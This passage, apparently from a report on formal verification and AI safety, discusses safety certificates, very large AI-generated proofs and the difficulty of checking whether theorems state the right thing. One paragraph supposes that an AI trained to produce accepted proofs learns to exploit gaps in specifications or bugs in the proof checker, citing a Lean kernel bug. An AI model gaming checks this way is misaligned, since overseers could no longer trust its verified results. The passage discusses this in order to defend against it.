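The programme's long-term aims still include more ambitious guarantees. One approach uses *certificates* that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller halves a room's deviation from its target temperature every minute, and draughts add at most 1 degree in that time. If the deviation is at most 2 degrees now, it will be at most 2/2 + 1 = 2 degrees a minute later. Since the same calculation applies every minute, this single step proves that the deviation never exceeds 2 degrees. For complicated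 systems, AI can train a second network to serve as the certificate, and the verifier must then check that this network satisfies a similar condition everywhere.

The thesis also lists as unsolved the problem of giving people who rely on a proof good reason to believe that it describes the system they are using. The faults in Claude's service illustrate this problem.

### Cheap proofs and the choice of statement

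In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues saw the specialised labour of writing proofs as a major obstacle, and expected AI to remove much of it. That has largely happened in mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI fully formalised in Lean its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that Anthropic's formal proof of the theorem is 13 million lines long.

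A program checks the 13 million lines, so nobody has to read them to trust the result, but people do have to read the statement. Fermat's fits on one line: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The statement is harder to check for quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI proved in 2026 that this theory exists mathematically, and a committee of five experts reviewed the result. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross et al., 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that OpenAI had constructed the right theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

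The committee could do this because physicists largely agree on what Yang–Mills theory is. There is no comparable definition of harm to check a safety theorem against.

A true theorem about a program can easily leave something out. The main theorem about lean-zip is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that copied its input without compressing anything would also satisfy this. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files, where the crash occurred.

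An AI system trained to produce accepted proofs could learn to exploit such omissions, or bugs in the checker. Dalrymple expects proof checkers to be much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But in July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its central checker. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Using a second checker helps, but Kumar also showed how one proof could exploit separate bugs in two checkers at once, as Lean (2026) acknowledges in its release notes.

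Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Easier proofs can help with that audit. Fonseca and colleagues suggest deliberately breaking a program and checking whether verification detects the change, as they did with a seven-line change to IronFleet. AI agents could try thousands of such changes and report every broken version that they can still prove correct. People would then have to decide which of those versions are unacceptable.
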